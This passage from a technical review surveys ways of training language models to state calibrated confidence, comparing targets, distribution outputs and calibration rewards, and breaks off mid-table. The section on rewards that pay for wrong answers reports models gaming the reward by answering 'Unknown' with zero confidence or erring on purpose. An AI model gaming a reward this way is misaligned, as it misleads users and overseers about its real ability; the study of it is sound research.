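The trained model almost always stated one of two confidences, 5% (on 494 questions) or 95% (on 498). The training targets probably explain this. On 85% of the training questions, either all ten samples were correct or none were, and training with cross-entropy and then decoding greedily favors the most common target over the average. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time and answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing the two numbers with 77% and 22% would bring ECE on these questions close to zero and leave AUROC unchanged.

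Cacioli compares the trained confidence with a ten-sample "self-consistency" signal that had an AUROC of 0.999, and estimates that training kept about 77.5% of that signal in a single reply. But the signal is the number of samples that match the reference answer, so it can't be computed for a new question without an answer key. It also doesn't measure agreement among the samples, since it is 0 when all ten give the same wrong answer. Agreement would have been the fair comparison, but Cacioli doesn't report its AUROC. The 77.5% also overstates how much training kept, because it is measured from an AUROC of 0 and chance is 0.5. Measured from chance, training kept 55% of the signal (0.274 out of 0.499).

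Two other comparison methods don't need the answer key for new questions, but both require access to the model's internals. The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, worse than the trained confidence. A linear probe on the untrained model's activations reached 0.805.

### Training confidence also changes the answers

Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57.2% to 49.7% in the successful run. It also fell to 49.6% in the filtered run, whose training set contained no wrong answers, so something else about the training must have caused most of the drop. In both runs, the loss covered the answer text as well as the confidence.

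An accuracy loss also makes AUROC harder to interpret, because the trained model is rating a different set of answers. If its new mistakes are easy to spot, AUROC can improve even though the model is no better at judging the answers it used to give. The same caution applies to Hager and colleagues' comparison. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add a confidence, which would separate the effect of better judgment from the effect of changed answers.

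Jang and colleagues used a masked loss to avoid training on the answer text, in a method they call Confidence-Supervised Fine-Tuning. They trained two small models with accuracy targets on about 750 GSM8K questions, then tested them on GSM8K and, without further training, on MATH-500 and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
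|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.207 | 0.057 | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.473 | 0.178 | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.225 | 0.065 | 65.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.193 | 0.055 | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.379 | 0.259 | 55.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 52.1% | 56.8% |

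Accuracy rose in every row. ECE also fell in every row, even for Qwen on MATH-500, where the ranking didn't improve. An overconfident model can reduce its ECE by lowering its confidence on every answer, without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

An experiment with random confidence labels supports the same conclusion. Training Llama on random labels lowered its ECE on GSM8K from 0.207 to roughly 0.107, which is about 0.05 higher than with the real labels. Random labels therefore achieved about two thirds of the reduction that real labels did, probably by teaching the model to stop saying 100%. They also removed most of the small accuracy gain.

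The trained Llama also checked its work more often, although no training example rewarded this. Jang and colleagues, using GPT-4.1 as the judge, found self-checking, such as "let me double-check", in 20% of its GSM8K replies, compared with under 1.5% before training. Checking was most common when confidence was low, and replies in the lowest confidence group were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's. When the model was trained on random labels, its replies were almost as short as before training, so the extra length seems to depend on informative targets. The experiments don't establish why. Hard questions might cause both the low confidence and the checking, without one leading to the other.

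In Cacioli's test on 498 MMLU questions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and its AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616, even though it had been trained only on trivia. Cacioli attributes the gain to the confidence targets because the model trained with shuffled targets scored 56.1%.

That control is weak because the three versions wrote their answers differently. The untrained model wrote "Answer: C", the trained one wrote a lowercase letter followed by the text of the option, and the one with shuffled targets mostly wrote long explanations. Each version therefore needed its own parser to find the chosen option. The parsers found an answer in all 498 replies from the untrained model, 470 from the trained one and only 66 from the one with shuffled targets. The 56.1% is therefore based on 66 replies that may not be typical of the other 432. Cacioli acknowledges that a change of format could also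 account for much of the gain. Comparing the option probabilities of all three versions would avoid the parsing problem.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

A confidence target can also come from asking the model to judge its own answers, without repeated sampling. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) asked Gemini 1.0 models whether each of their own answers was true or false. The target was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". This takes one extra pass per answer instead of 100 samples per question.

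They corrected these scores by isotonic regression and translated them into phrases, using a survey of how people interpret probability words. For example, "likely" stood for 0.75 to 0.86 and "unlikely" for 0.18 to 0.39. They also limited the number of examples in each range so that high-confidence examples wouldn't dominate the training set. Removing wrong answers made no significant difference, unlike in Cacioli's experiment. One likely reason is that correct answers with low scores remained in the training set.

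Chaudhry and colleagues converted the trained models' phrases back into numbers and found that they were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, another trivia-style dataset. This held for two model sizes, before and after instruction tuning. Calibration was best when the phrase followed the answer, which fits Jang and colleagues' results on placement.

The successful tests cover only datasets on which the target was already good. Chaudhry and colleagues had also planned to use TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but they left it out of the training because the models judged their own answers poorly there, even after isotonic correction.

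*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a model to express uncertainty in natural language. The method converts disagreement among the model's sampled replies into five levels of uncertainty, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 writes training answers hedged to match. The levels are based on agreement alone, with no correction for accuracy, so a mistake the model repeats across samples would get confident wording.

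### Reading the target from internal activations

Xi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of targets by changing only the confidence numbers in their training traces. Two of their targets came from a probe, a logistic regression that read a model's activations just before it wrote its answer. They fitted the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the answer would be correct. One target was each trace's own probe score, and the other was the average score of all 20 traces for the question. They compared both with accuracy and agreement targets.

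All the trained models learned from TriviaQA traces. The "other" columns average the results on three further sets of factual questions.

| Target | Qwen3-14B ECE, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B AUROC, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B ECE, other | Ministral-8B ECE, TriviaQA | Ministral-8B AUROC, TriviaQA | Ministral-8B ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.634 |
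| Accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.123 | 0.826 | 0.251 |
| Agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0.809 | 0.169 |
| Probe, each trace | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.887 | 0.140 |
| Probe, question average | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.894 | 0.089 |

The improvements came from replacing the confidence values in the training traces. When Xi and colleagues trained on traces that kept the model's original confidence values, Qwen's ECE stayed high, at 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 elsewhere.

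Accuracy targets use the answer key, but they gave worse calibration on TriviaQA than both agreement targets and the probe. The share of correct samples predicted a training question's true accuracy more closely than the probe did, so a more accurate target evidently doesn't always produce a better-calibrated model.

To find out why, Xi and colleagues built mixed targets for Qwen. One set ranked the traces as the accuracy targets did but used the probe's values, which were less extreme. This reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.096 to 0.047 but didn't help on the other benchmarks. Another set combined the probe's ranking with the accuracy targets' values, which reduced ECE on the other benchmarks from 0.228 to 0.145.

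They explain the second result by saying that a model can learn the probe's ranking because the ranking comes from the model's own activations. Accuracy also varies between questions for reasons that those activations don't reflect. The model can memorize these differences in accuracy for its training questions but can't apply them to new ones. In line with this, the models matched their training targets more closely when the ranking came from the probe.

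The pattern also appeared on MMLU with the options in random order. All the trained versions of Qwen answered about 84% of questions correctly, but ECE was 0.109 with accuracy targets and 0.023 with the probe's targets. Neither target prevented high confidence in repeated mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method, including the probe itself.

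ConfTuner, the method with a Brier-based loss, came fairly close to the probe in one run on Qwen. Its ECE was 0.048 on TriviaQA and 0.125 on the other benchmarks, where it ranked answers best of all. But it trains only the final confidence number. When a reply also included a confidence in its reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points 28% of the time, compared with 0.1% after training on individual probe scores.

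### Ranking questions and ranking answers

A model can have a high AUROC in these experiments without being able to pick the right answer from several candidates. Suppose a model is right in nine of ten attempts at one question and in one of ten at another. It gives 90% confidence for every answer to the easy question and 10% for every answer to the hard one. Across all 20 answers, ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.90. But the confidence can't be used to tell which answer to either question is correct, because it is the same for every answer to that question.

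Xi and colleagues measured this difference for their probe. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than answer frequency. The trained Qwen's stated confidence also had limited use for choosing among answers to the same question. With 16 replies per question, choosing the reply with the highest stated confidence was 1.3 points less accurate than a vote weighted by confidence, and the weighted vote was not clearly better than a simple majority. Accuracy targets can't teach a model to rank answers to the same question, because those answers all get the same target. Answer frequencies do differ between answers, but Hager and colleagues report AUROC only across all questions together.

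Training a model to state accurate confidence values is harder than training it to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), a follow-up by Cacioli, training on probe scores recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. But the reported ECE of 0.042 comes from a further correction after training, which fits a curve to the model's confidence on questions with known answers. *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026), a later paper by Jang and colleagues, reports that training on one family of tasks can worsen both calibration and accuracy on another.

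None of these experiments trained a model to state percentages based on corrected answer frequencies. Hager and colleagues corrected the frequencies but trained the model to express confidence in phrases, while Xi and colleagues trained the model to state percentages but used raw frequencies. The probe in Xi and colleagues' experiment also had an advantage over the raw frequencies because it learned from thousands of correct answers. A fair comparison would use the same answers to correct the frequencies.

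Training on single answers also leaves the confidences for different answers unconnected. Xi and colleagues added up the confidences that Qwen stated for mutually exclusive answers to the same TriviaQA question, which should total at most 1. The total exceeded 2 on 33% of the questions before training and on 13% after training on the probe's scores.

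## Experiments that train a model to output the whole distribution

A full distribution can't give high confidence to several incompatible answers, because its probabilities sum to one. It also includes the rival answers. In the running example, a reader who sees only "A, 45%" doesn't know how many alternatives to check. The corrected values, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.48 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.06 each for C and D, so B is the only serious rival. Probabilities that sum to one can still be wrong, since a model could give 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the others on every question.

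No published experiment seems to have trained a model to write out a list of answers and use how often it sampled each one as that answer's probability. One related experiment used vote counts from a model's own traces as soft targets for its option probabilities. Others used probabilities read after reasoning, semantic embeddings of sampled answers, or rewards for correctness.

### Vote shares from four traces

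*Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer multiple-choice questions in one forward pass. The model reads the question and outputs a probability for each option, without writing any text.

Qwen3.8-27B produced the soft targets. It wrote 16,040 questions, each with an intended answer, and then answered every question four times with written reasoning. An option's target was its share of the readable answers. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B on these targets. Only Qwen3.8-27B learned from its own output.

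A question stayed in the training set only if at least three of the four traces agreed on an answer and it matched the intended one. This left 10,331 questions. Neither filter checked the answer against an outside reference, and together they removed most of the targets that split probability across options. The paper's counts imply that over 90% of the remaining questions had unanimous votes, which makes the target 1 for one option and 0 for the rest. That probably explains why soft targets did about as well as hard targets that named only the majority answer.

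The votes did contain information about reliability. Another model, gpt-5.5, gave the same answer as the majority on 94% of the unanimous questions, 64% of those with three-quarters agreement and 52% of those with less. If gpt-5.5 were always right, frequencies of 1.00 and 0.75 would overstate the majority's accuracy by 6 and 11 percentage points.

The training data also included ordinary questions with correct answers. Each question's target was either a correct answer or a set of vote shares, so no question had the mixed target derived earlier. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B. The ECE figures come from questions that Chen and colleagues used during development.

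| Training | Accuracy, human-labeled test | ECE, development questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0.031 |
| Correct answers | 75.2% | 0.150 |
| Correct answers and vote shares | 76.7% | 0.082 |
| Correct answers on a wider range of tasks | 76.3% | 0.057 |
| Wider range of tasks and vote shares | 77.0% | 0.065 |

Adding vote shares to the correct answers nearly halved ECE, but so did adding a wider range of tasks with ordinary hard labels. The untrained model was the best calibrated. The comparison is also biased toward the vote shares, because the model trained only on correct answers took about twice as many steps and went over its data almost three times, which made it overconfident. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the ECE differences by fitting a single temperature. The accuracy gain from adding only vote shares is also uncertain. It was 0.9 points in the preregistered analysis,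 which used two of the three training runs, and the interval just includes zero.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence that the reasoning improved the targets. They replaced the reasoned answers with answers that Qwen3.8-27B gave directly, keeping the same questions and number of steps, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.4 points across the evaluation sets. In a later check, Gemma did about as well with targets from its own reasoning as with targets from Qwen's.

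Reasoning doesn't always help, however. Taking a majority vote over four reasoning traces, instead of answering directly, raised the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 67.5% to 93.5% on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, but lowered it from 85.7% to 69.6% on CommitmentBank, which asks whether a speaker is committed to a claim. Targets taken from traces on questions like CommitmentBank's would teach the model worse answers than it already gives.

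Chen and colleagues also used the second-place probability to decide when to reason. Their system accepted the direct answer when the probabilities of the top two options were far apart and otherwise had the untrained model reason. At the median, this recovered 92% of the accuracy advantage of reasoning on the development questions while generating 27% to 58% as many tokens. Sending the same share of questions to the reasoning model at random recovered only 20% to 35%. Gemma took 41 milliseconds to answer directly and 7.4 seconds with reasoning, so the time savings can be large.

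### Probabilities read after reasoning

Counting four votes gives a coarse target. Averaging the option probabilities at the end of each trace, as described earlier, gives a finer one. With only one or two traces per question, the average is still noisy, but the errors are random and can average out over many similar training questions.

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, used this kind of target without using any correct answers. They recorded the probability a model gave each option at the end of its reasoning, averaged these probabilities over two traces, and trained the same model to output the averages in one forward pass. The table compares the trained models, called SII-Decision, with their base models on 10,938 English and Chinese questions from JEVal, a benchmark the paper introduces. The Brier score covers all the options.

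| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 61.4% | 0.253 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 70.7% | 0.172 | 0.489 |
| SII-Decision-4B | 71.9% | 0.084 | 0.383 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 73.8% | 0.170 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 79.5% | 0.101 | 0.319 |
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2% | 0.015 | 0.279 |

The trained models were about as accurate in one pass as their base models with reasoning, and the larger one took about 0.1 seconds per question. It is less clear how much the training improved calibration, because the base models generated their replies as text. Chen and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.031 for the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's option probabilities, though on different questions. Some of the improvement on JEVal may therefore come from using option probabilities instead of generated text.

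A low ECE on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee good probabilities elsewhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options in one pass, had an ECE of 0.053 on JEVal. In controlled probability experiments, Duan and colleagues found that Jev often identified the most likely outcome but substantially overstated its probability.

*FunDM* (2026) uses a target that takes less computation to produce. It trains a small output layer, attached partway through a frozen model, to match the option probabilities that the full model gives directly. This saves computation on each new question, but the targets contain no information from reasoning or correct answers, so the output layer can at best reproduce the calibration the model already had.

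### How GLiDE combines its teachers

GLiDE, a family of models from the company Fastino Labs, mixes several kinds of training target. Allahyar and colleagues built its reasoning teacher from Qwen3.8-27B, which is also the student's base model. They generated reasoning traces for training questions, kept about 6,400 that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned the base model on them. They then had the resulting model reason through another 135,000 questions and recorded the probability it gave each option afterward. The paper doesn't specify whether each recorded distribution came from one trace or several. Finally, they trained the model further to predict these distributions without writing any reasoning, so it could serve as both a direct teacher and a reasoning teacher.

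The student's target depends on how confident the direct teacher is. If that teacher gives any option at least 0.80, its probabilities become the target. Otherwise the target is the average of the probabilities with and without reasoning:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teacher | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After reasoning | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Target | 0.300 | 0.625 | 0.075 |

In this made-up example, reasoning moves the lead from A to B. But if the direct teacher had given A 0.85, the target would not have used the reasoning, even if the reasoning corrected a mistake. The loss gives a weight of 0.3 to the correct answer, which lowers a mistaken 0.85 to about 0.60 in the student's best output, so the wrong answer would still rank first.

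Allahyar and colleagues also changed the student's architecture. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the background text without using the question that follows. They removed this restriction from 16 of the 64 layers, which lets the model use the question when processing the text and compare the options with one another.

The last stage of training used 374,720 questions. Its targets combined the outputs of existing single-pass models, an earlier version of GLiDE and an annotator model. Allahyar and colleagues used known answers to decide how much weight to give each of these teachers on each kind of task, and they replaced the target when the teachers agreed on a wrong answer. GLiDE therefore learned from probabilities read after reasoning and from other models' outputs, but not from answer counts over its own traces.

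The 27-billion-parameter GLiDE model ranked first among 225 models on the 22 October 2026 edition of the Hugging Face Decision Index, a leaderboard whose test questions are hidden from developers. It scored 71.5, and the runner-up scored 69.8. It also ranked first on the part of the test that covers new domains. Its median response time was 93 milliseconds.

On the leaderboard's calibration sample, GLiDE was 81.5% accurate with an average confidence of 82.6%, and its ECE was 0.020. It gave 56% of its answers a confidence above 0.90, and 97.4% of those were correct. Allahyar and colleagues applied no temperature scaling or other correction after training. Calibration was worse on knowledge questions (ECE 0.075) than on language tasks (ECE 0.018). Three models with higher ECE had slightly better Brier scores because they were more accurate.

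It is hard to tell how much of this came from the soft targets. In a test with 125,000 training questions, accuracy on held-out questions was 87.0% with correct answers as targets and the standard architecture. It rose to 88.4% with the new architecture and to 89.2% with soft targets added. Each version had only one training run, and Allahyar and colleagues say that each gain is within the normal variation between runs. They credit the soft targets for GLiDE's calibration, but this test didn't measure calibration.

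A comparison with Drex Max suggests that training matters. Drex Max is also built on Qwen3.8-27B and has the same two architectural changes (the freer attention and a new output layer), but it scored 66.6 on the same leaderboard, about five points less than GLiDE. Their training differed in several ways, though, including a reinforcement-learning stage that only Drex Max had.

Smaller GLiDE models were trained to match the output of the best 27-billion-parameter version, whose ECE was 0.021. The 9-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.017, but the 2-billion and 0.8-billion-parameter models had ECEs of 0.066 and 0.076. A small model can be less well calibrated than its targets, since it may be unable to reproduce them on new questions.

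### Predicting a distribution over meanings

These methods all need a fixed set of options. For open-ended questions, a developer would normally have to merge equivalent answers before counting them. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this step in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*. They sampled 32 answers to each question and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a point, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. For example, "Melbourne" and "It was Melbourne" would nearly coincide, while "Canberra" would be farther away.

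They then trained a small separate network to predict where the points fall. It reads the language model's internal activations $h$ at the last token of the question, before the model has generated any answer. Its output is a density over possible points $z$, built from several bell-shaped clusters:

$$q(z\mid h)=\sum_k \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\bigl(z;\mu_k(h),\sigma_k^2(h)\bigr).$$

For each cluster $k$, the network predicts a weight $\pi_k$, a center $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$. Training raises the predicted density at the 32 sampled points, much as cross-entropy training raises the probability of frequent answers. These points come from the language model's own answers, so training needs no answer key. The language model itself doesn't change.

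As a measure of uncertainty, Phillips and colleagues used the entropy

$$H_2=-\log\int q(z\mid h)^2\,dz,$$

which is high when the predicted density is spread out. For a list of distinct answers, the integral becomes the sum of the squared frequencies, which is the chance that two traces agree. In the running example this is 0.46, so the entropy is 0.77.

The experiment covered seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each network learned from 4,000 questions, taken either from TriviaQA or from the MMLU questions that make sense without their answer options. The table shows how well each method predicted which of 1,000 new questions the model would get wrong, averaged over the seven models.

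| Method | Samples per new question | Needs correct answers for training | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | No | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the sampled points | 32 | No | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Predicted density | 0 | No | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Classifier trained on correctness | 0 | Yes | 0.771 | 0.679 |

The network did about as well as the spread of the 32 points it was trained to predict. Phillips and colleagues suggest that it has an advantage over sampling when all 32 answers are the same. Their spread is then zero even if they are wrong, but the network can still predict some uncertainty based on similar questions. Semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning, did much better on TriviaQA. The main weakness on that dataset therefore seems to be measuring disagreement by distance, since predicting the spread worked about as well as calculating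 it from samples.

The density was much less useful for judging a particular answer. It separated the model's answer from an answer to some other question well, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones poorly, at 0.52 to 0.62. When Phillips and colleagues used it to choose among four MMLU options, they got the correct one 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The density seems to capture what kind of answer fits a question, such as a city or a date, better than which city or date is correct.

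A density also differs from a probability because it depends on the scale of the embedding space and can be greater than 1. The experiment therefore measured discrimination and did not show whether this method can give calibrated probabilities for individual answers.

### Lists that the model writes out

To write a distribution as text, a model has to come up with the candidate answers and assign them probabilities. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 language models could summarize the answers they would give if sampled many times. A summary scored well if it contained the information needed to predict those answers. Prompting, reasoning, supervised fine-tuning and DPO all failed to produce faithful summaries. Models could describe their answers accurately only with explicit independent sampling. This may be the closest attempt yet to train a model to write out its own answer distribution,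 but it tested free-text summaries, so numerical lists might still work.

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) first prompted a model, without training it, to reason about all the possible answers and give them probabilities that sum to 1. In a second experiment, they added reinforcement learning. The reward is higher when the top answer is correct and lower when its probability is far from the outcome. If the probabilities don't sum to 1, the reward is −1, the same as for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

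The training target is correctness, not sampled answer frequencies. The reward depends only on the top answer's probability, so the model can divide the remaining probability among the other answers in any way. The table gives top-answer ECE for three formats: one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a confidence each, and the full list.

| Model and questions | One answer | Two guesses | Full list |
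|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-4B after training, multiple choice | 0.318 | 0.261 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-4B after training, open-ended | 0.254 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

The full list gave the lowest ECE in every row, and accuracy differed by less than three points between formats. Much of the improvement seems to come from making the probabilities sum to one. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When Wang, Ma and Liu divided those numbers by their total, ECE fell to 0.109, lower than when the model made the probabilities sum to one itself. However, discrimination was slightly better when the model did this itself (0.760 against 0.750).

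On competition math, asking Qwen3-4B for a full list lowered its OlympiadBench accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305, although training largely reversed these effects. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that step-by-step reasoning leads to one result and leaves little room for alternatives. Repeated sampling could supply the alternatives, because separate traces can end in different answers. Math would therefore be a good test of using answer frequencies to train a model to list several answers.

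### Asking about each rival separately

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that rates competing answers one at a time. If it doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is, it might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, although at most one can be true. They suggest that a model that knows little about a subject is more willing to accept a claim simply because the prompt mentions it.

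Their method, DINCO, adjusts for this without training. The model generates alternatives to its answer $c_0$ and rates its confidence $f$ in each one separately. DINCO then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_c w_c f(c)\bigr)}.$$

The weights $w_c$ reduce the influence of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. If the answer gets 0.90 and two distinct alternatives that contradict it get 0.80 and 0.70, the adjusted confidence is 0.90/2.40, or 0.375.

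When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the model's total confidence across incompatible answers tended to be higher for questions it got wrong. High confidence in several such answers can therefore be a sign of error, which the confidence in a single answer would not show.

DINCO averages the adjusted confidence with the answer's frequency among sampled replies. The two often differ. Qwen3-8B gave its highest rating to the answer it was most likely to generate on only 592 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Compared with the best alternative method, DINCO lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. It did better with 10 calls to the model than answer frequencies did with 100. A developer could use the combined measure as a training target instead of raw frequencies, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't test this.

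### Answers missing from the list

A list of answers to an open-ended question may leave out the correct one. If that happens on 15% of questions, the listed answers should have a total probability of 0.85 on average, and the remaining 0.15 belongs in an "other" category.

Wang, Ma and Liu included a "None of the above" category for open-ended questions. Removing it raised ECE from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. DINCO has no such category, but it leaves room for missing answers by not scaling the confidences up when they total less than 1.

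Answer frequencies alone can't show how much probability "other" should get. Suppose 100 traces give three answers 62, 27 and 8 times, and three more answers once each. A list of the top three would leave 0.03 for "other". The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method based on the number of answers that appeared only once, also suggests about a 3% chance that the next trace will give a new answer. Both figures describe what the model will output, but the chance that the correct answer is missing from the list can be much higher. Qwen3-8B got only 3% of its SimpleQA answers right, so an accurate list for those questions would probably put most of its probability on "other", even when the traces all give the same answer.

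A developer can set the target for "other" the same way as a corrected frequency, by counting how often the list omits the correct answer on similar questions with known answers. The resulting lists can be calibrated but of little use, since a model that puts 0.97 on "other" may be right 97% of the time without suggesting a plausible answer.

Unlike "none of the above", which is either true or false, an "I don't know" option is never the correct answer to the question, so a tester can't check its calibration in the same way. Allahyar and colleagues include it among GLiDE's options on knowledge questions, with targets based on whether the student was right and how confident it was. Any probability assigned to "I don't know" lowers the others. If it receives 0.30, a calibrated list of 0.60 and 0.40 falls to 0.42 and 0.28 and looks underconfident. Dividing both numbers by the remaining 0.70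 restores the original probabilities.

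## Rewarding calibrated answers instead of copying sampled frequencies

Most of the methods described so far calculate a target for each question before training starts, then train the model to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model instead answers a training question several times, a program scores each reply, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. If the score (the reward) depends on both the answer and the stated confidence, the model can learn what confidence to state without a precomputed target.

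When developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers and states a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

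$$R=c-(s-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the two-outcome Brier score.

### Expected reward at 60% and 90% confidence

Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The model could state that chance accurately or claim 90%.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 |
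| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27 |

The exaggeration costs 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 gap. In general, if the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p^2-(s-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals $p$. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the running example, the corrected values were 0.45 for A and 0.36 for B. If those are the true chances, the average reward is 0.20 for answering A with 45% confidence and 0.13 for answering B with 36% confidence. A model that can't tell this question apart from others with the same frequencies should therefore answer A every time.

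Unlike copying frequencies, maximizing the RLCR reward would lead the model to give A in all 100 traces instead of 62, while A's chance of being right stayed at 45%. Its answer frequencies would no longer be a useful measure of confidence, leaving only the stated number.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The correctness term is essential because, if the reward were only the negative squared error, a model could get the best possible score, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with 0% confidence. The weight on the confidence penalty, $k$, matters too. An answer with probability $p$ of being right, given with accurate confidence, receives an average reward of $p-kp(1-p)$. When $k$ is 2, this is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so a deliberate mistake scores higher than an honest attempt. If log-loss replaces the squared error, the same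 happens below about 65%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested whether models exploit such rewards. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two of the supplied paragraphs. They removed two paragraphs at random, which made some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy after training.

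| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log-loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Negative squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence.

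Models don't always learn this strategy. On the BigMath problems, doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model got right only 32% of the time. On DeepMath-103K, another set of math problems, the same change reduced accuracy to almost zero.

A developer can also choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3 lowers RLCR's expected reward by 0.09 compared with stating 0.6. One alternative gives $s$ for a right answer and $s+\ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one, where $s$ is the stated confidence. Under this reward, the drop is 0.25 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.3. In most of the tests, models trained on rewards of this kind were less overconfident than those trained on rewards that penalize overconfidence less.

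In theory, a model never gains by giving a wrong answer under this alternative. But the proof of this covers only the best possible reply, which training isn't guaranteed to find. On the easiest third of the difficulty scale in DeepMath-103K, the alternative reached an accuracy of only 33%, compared with 53% for rewarding correctness alone.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each missing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They tested the model, without further training, on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense. They compared it with a model rewarded only for correctness, and with that same model plus a separate classifier of the same size, trained to predict whether the model's answers were right.

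| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
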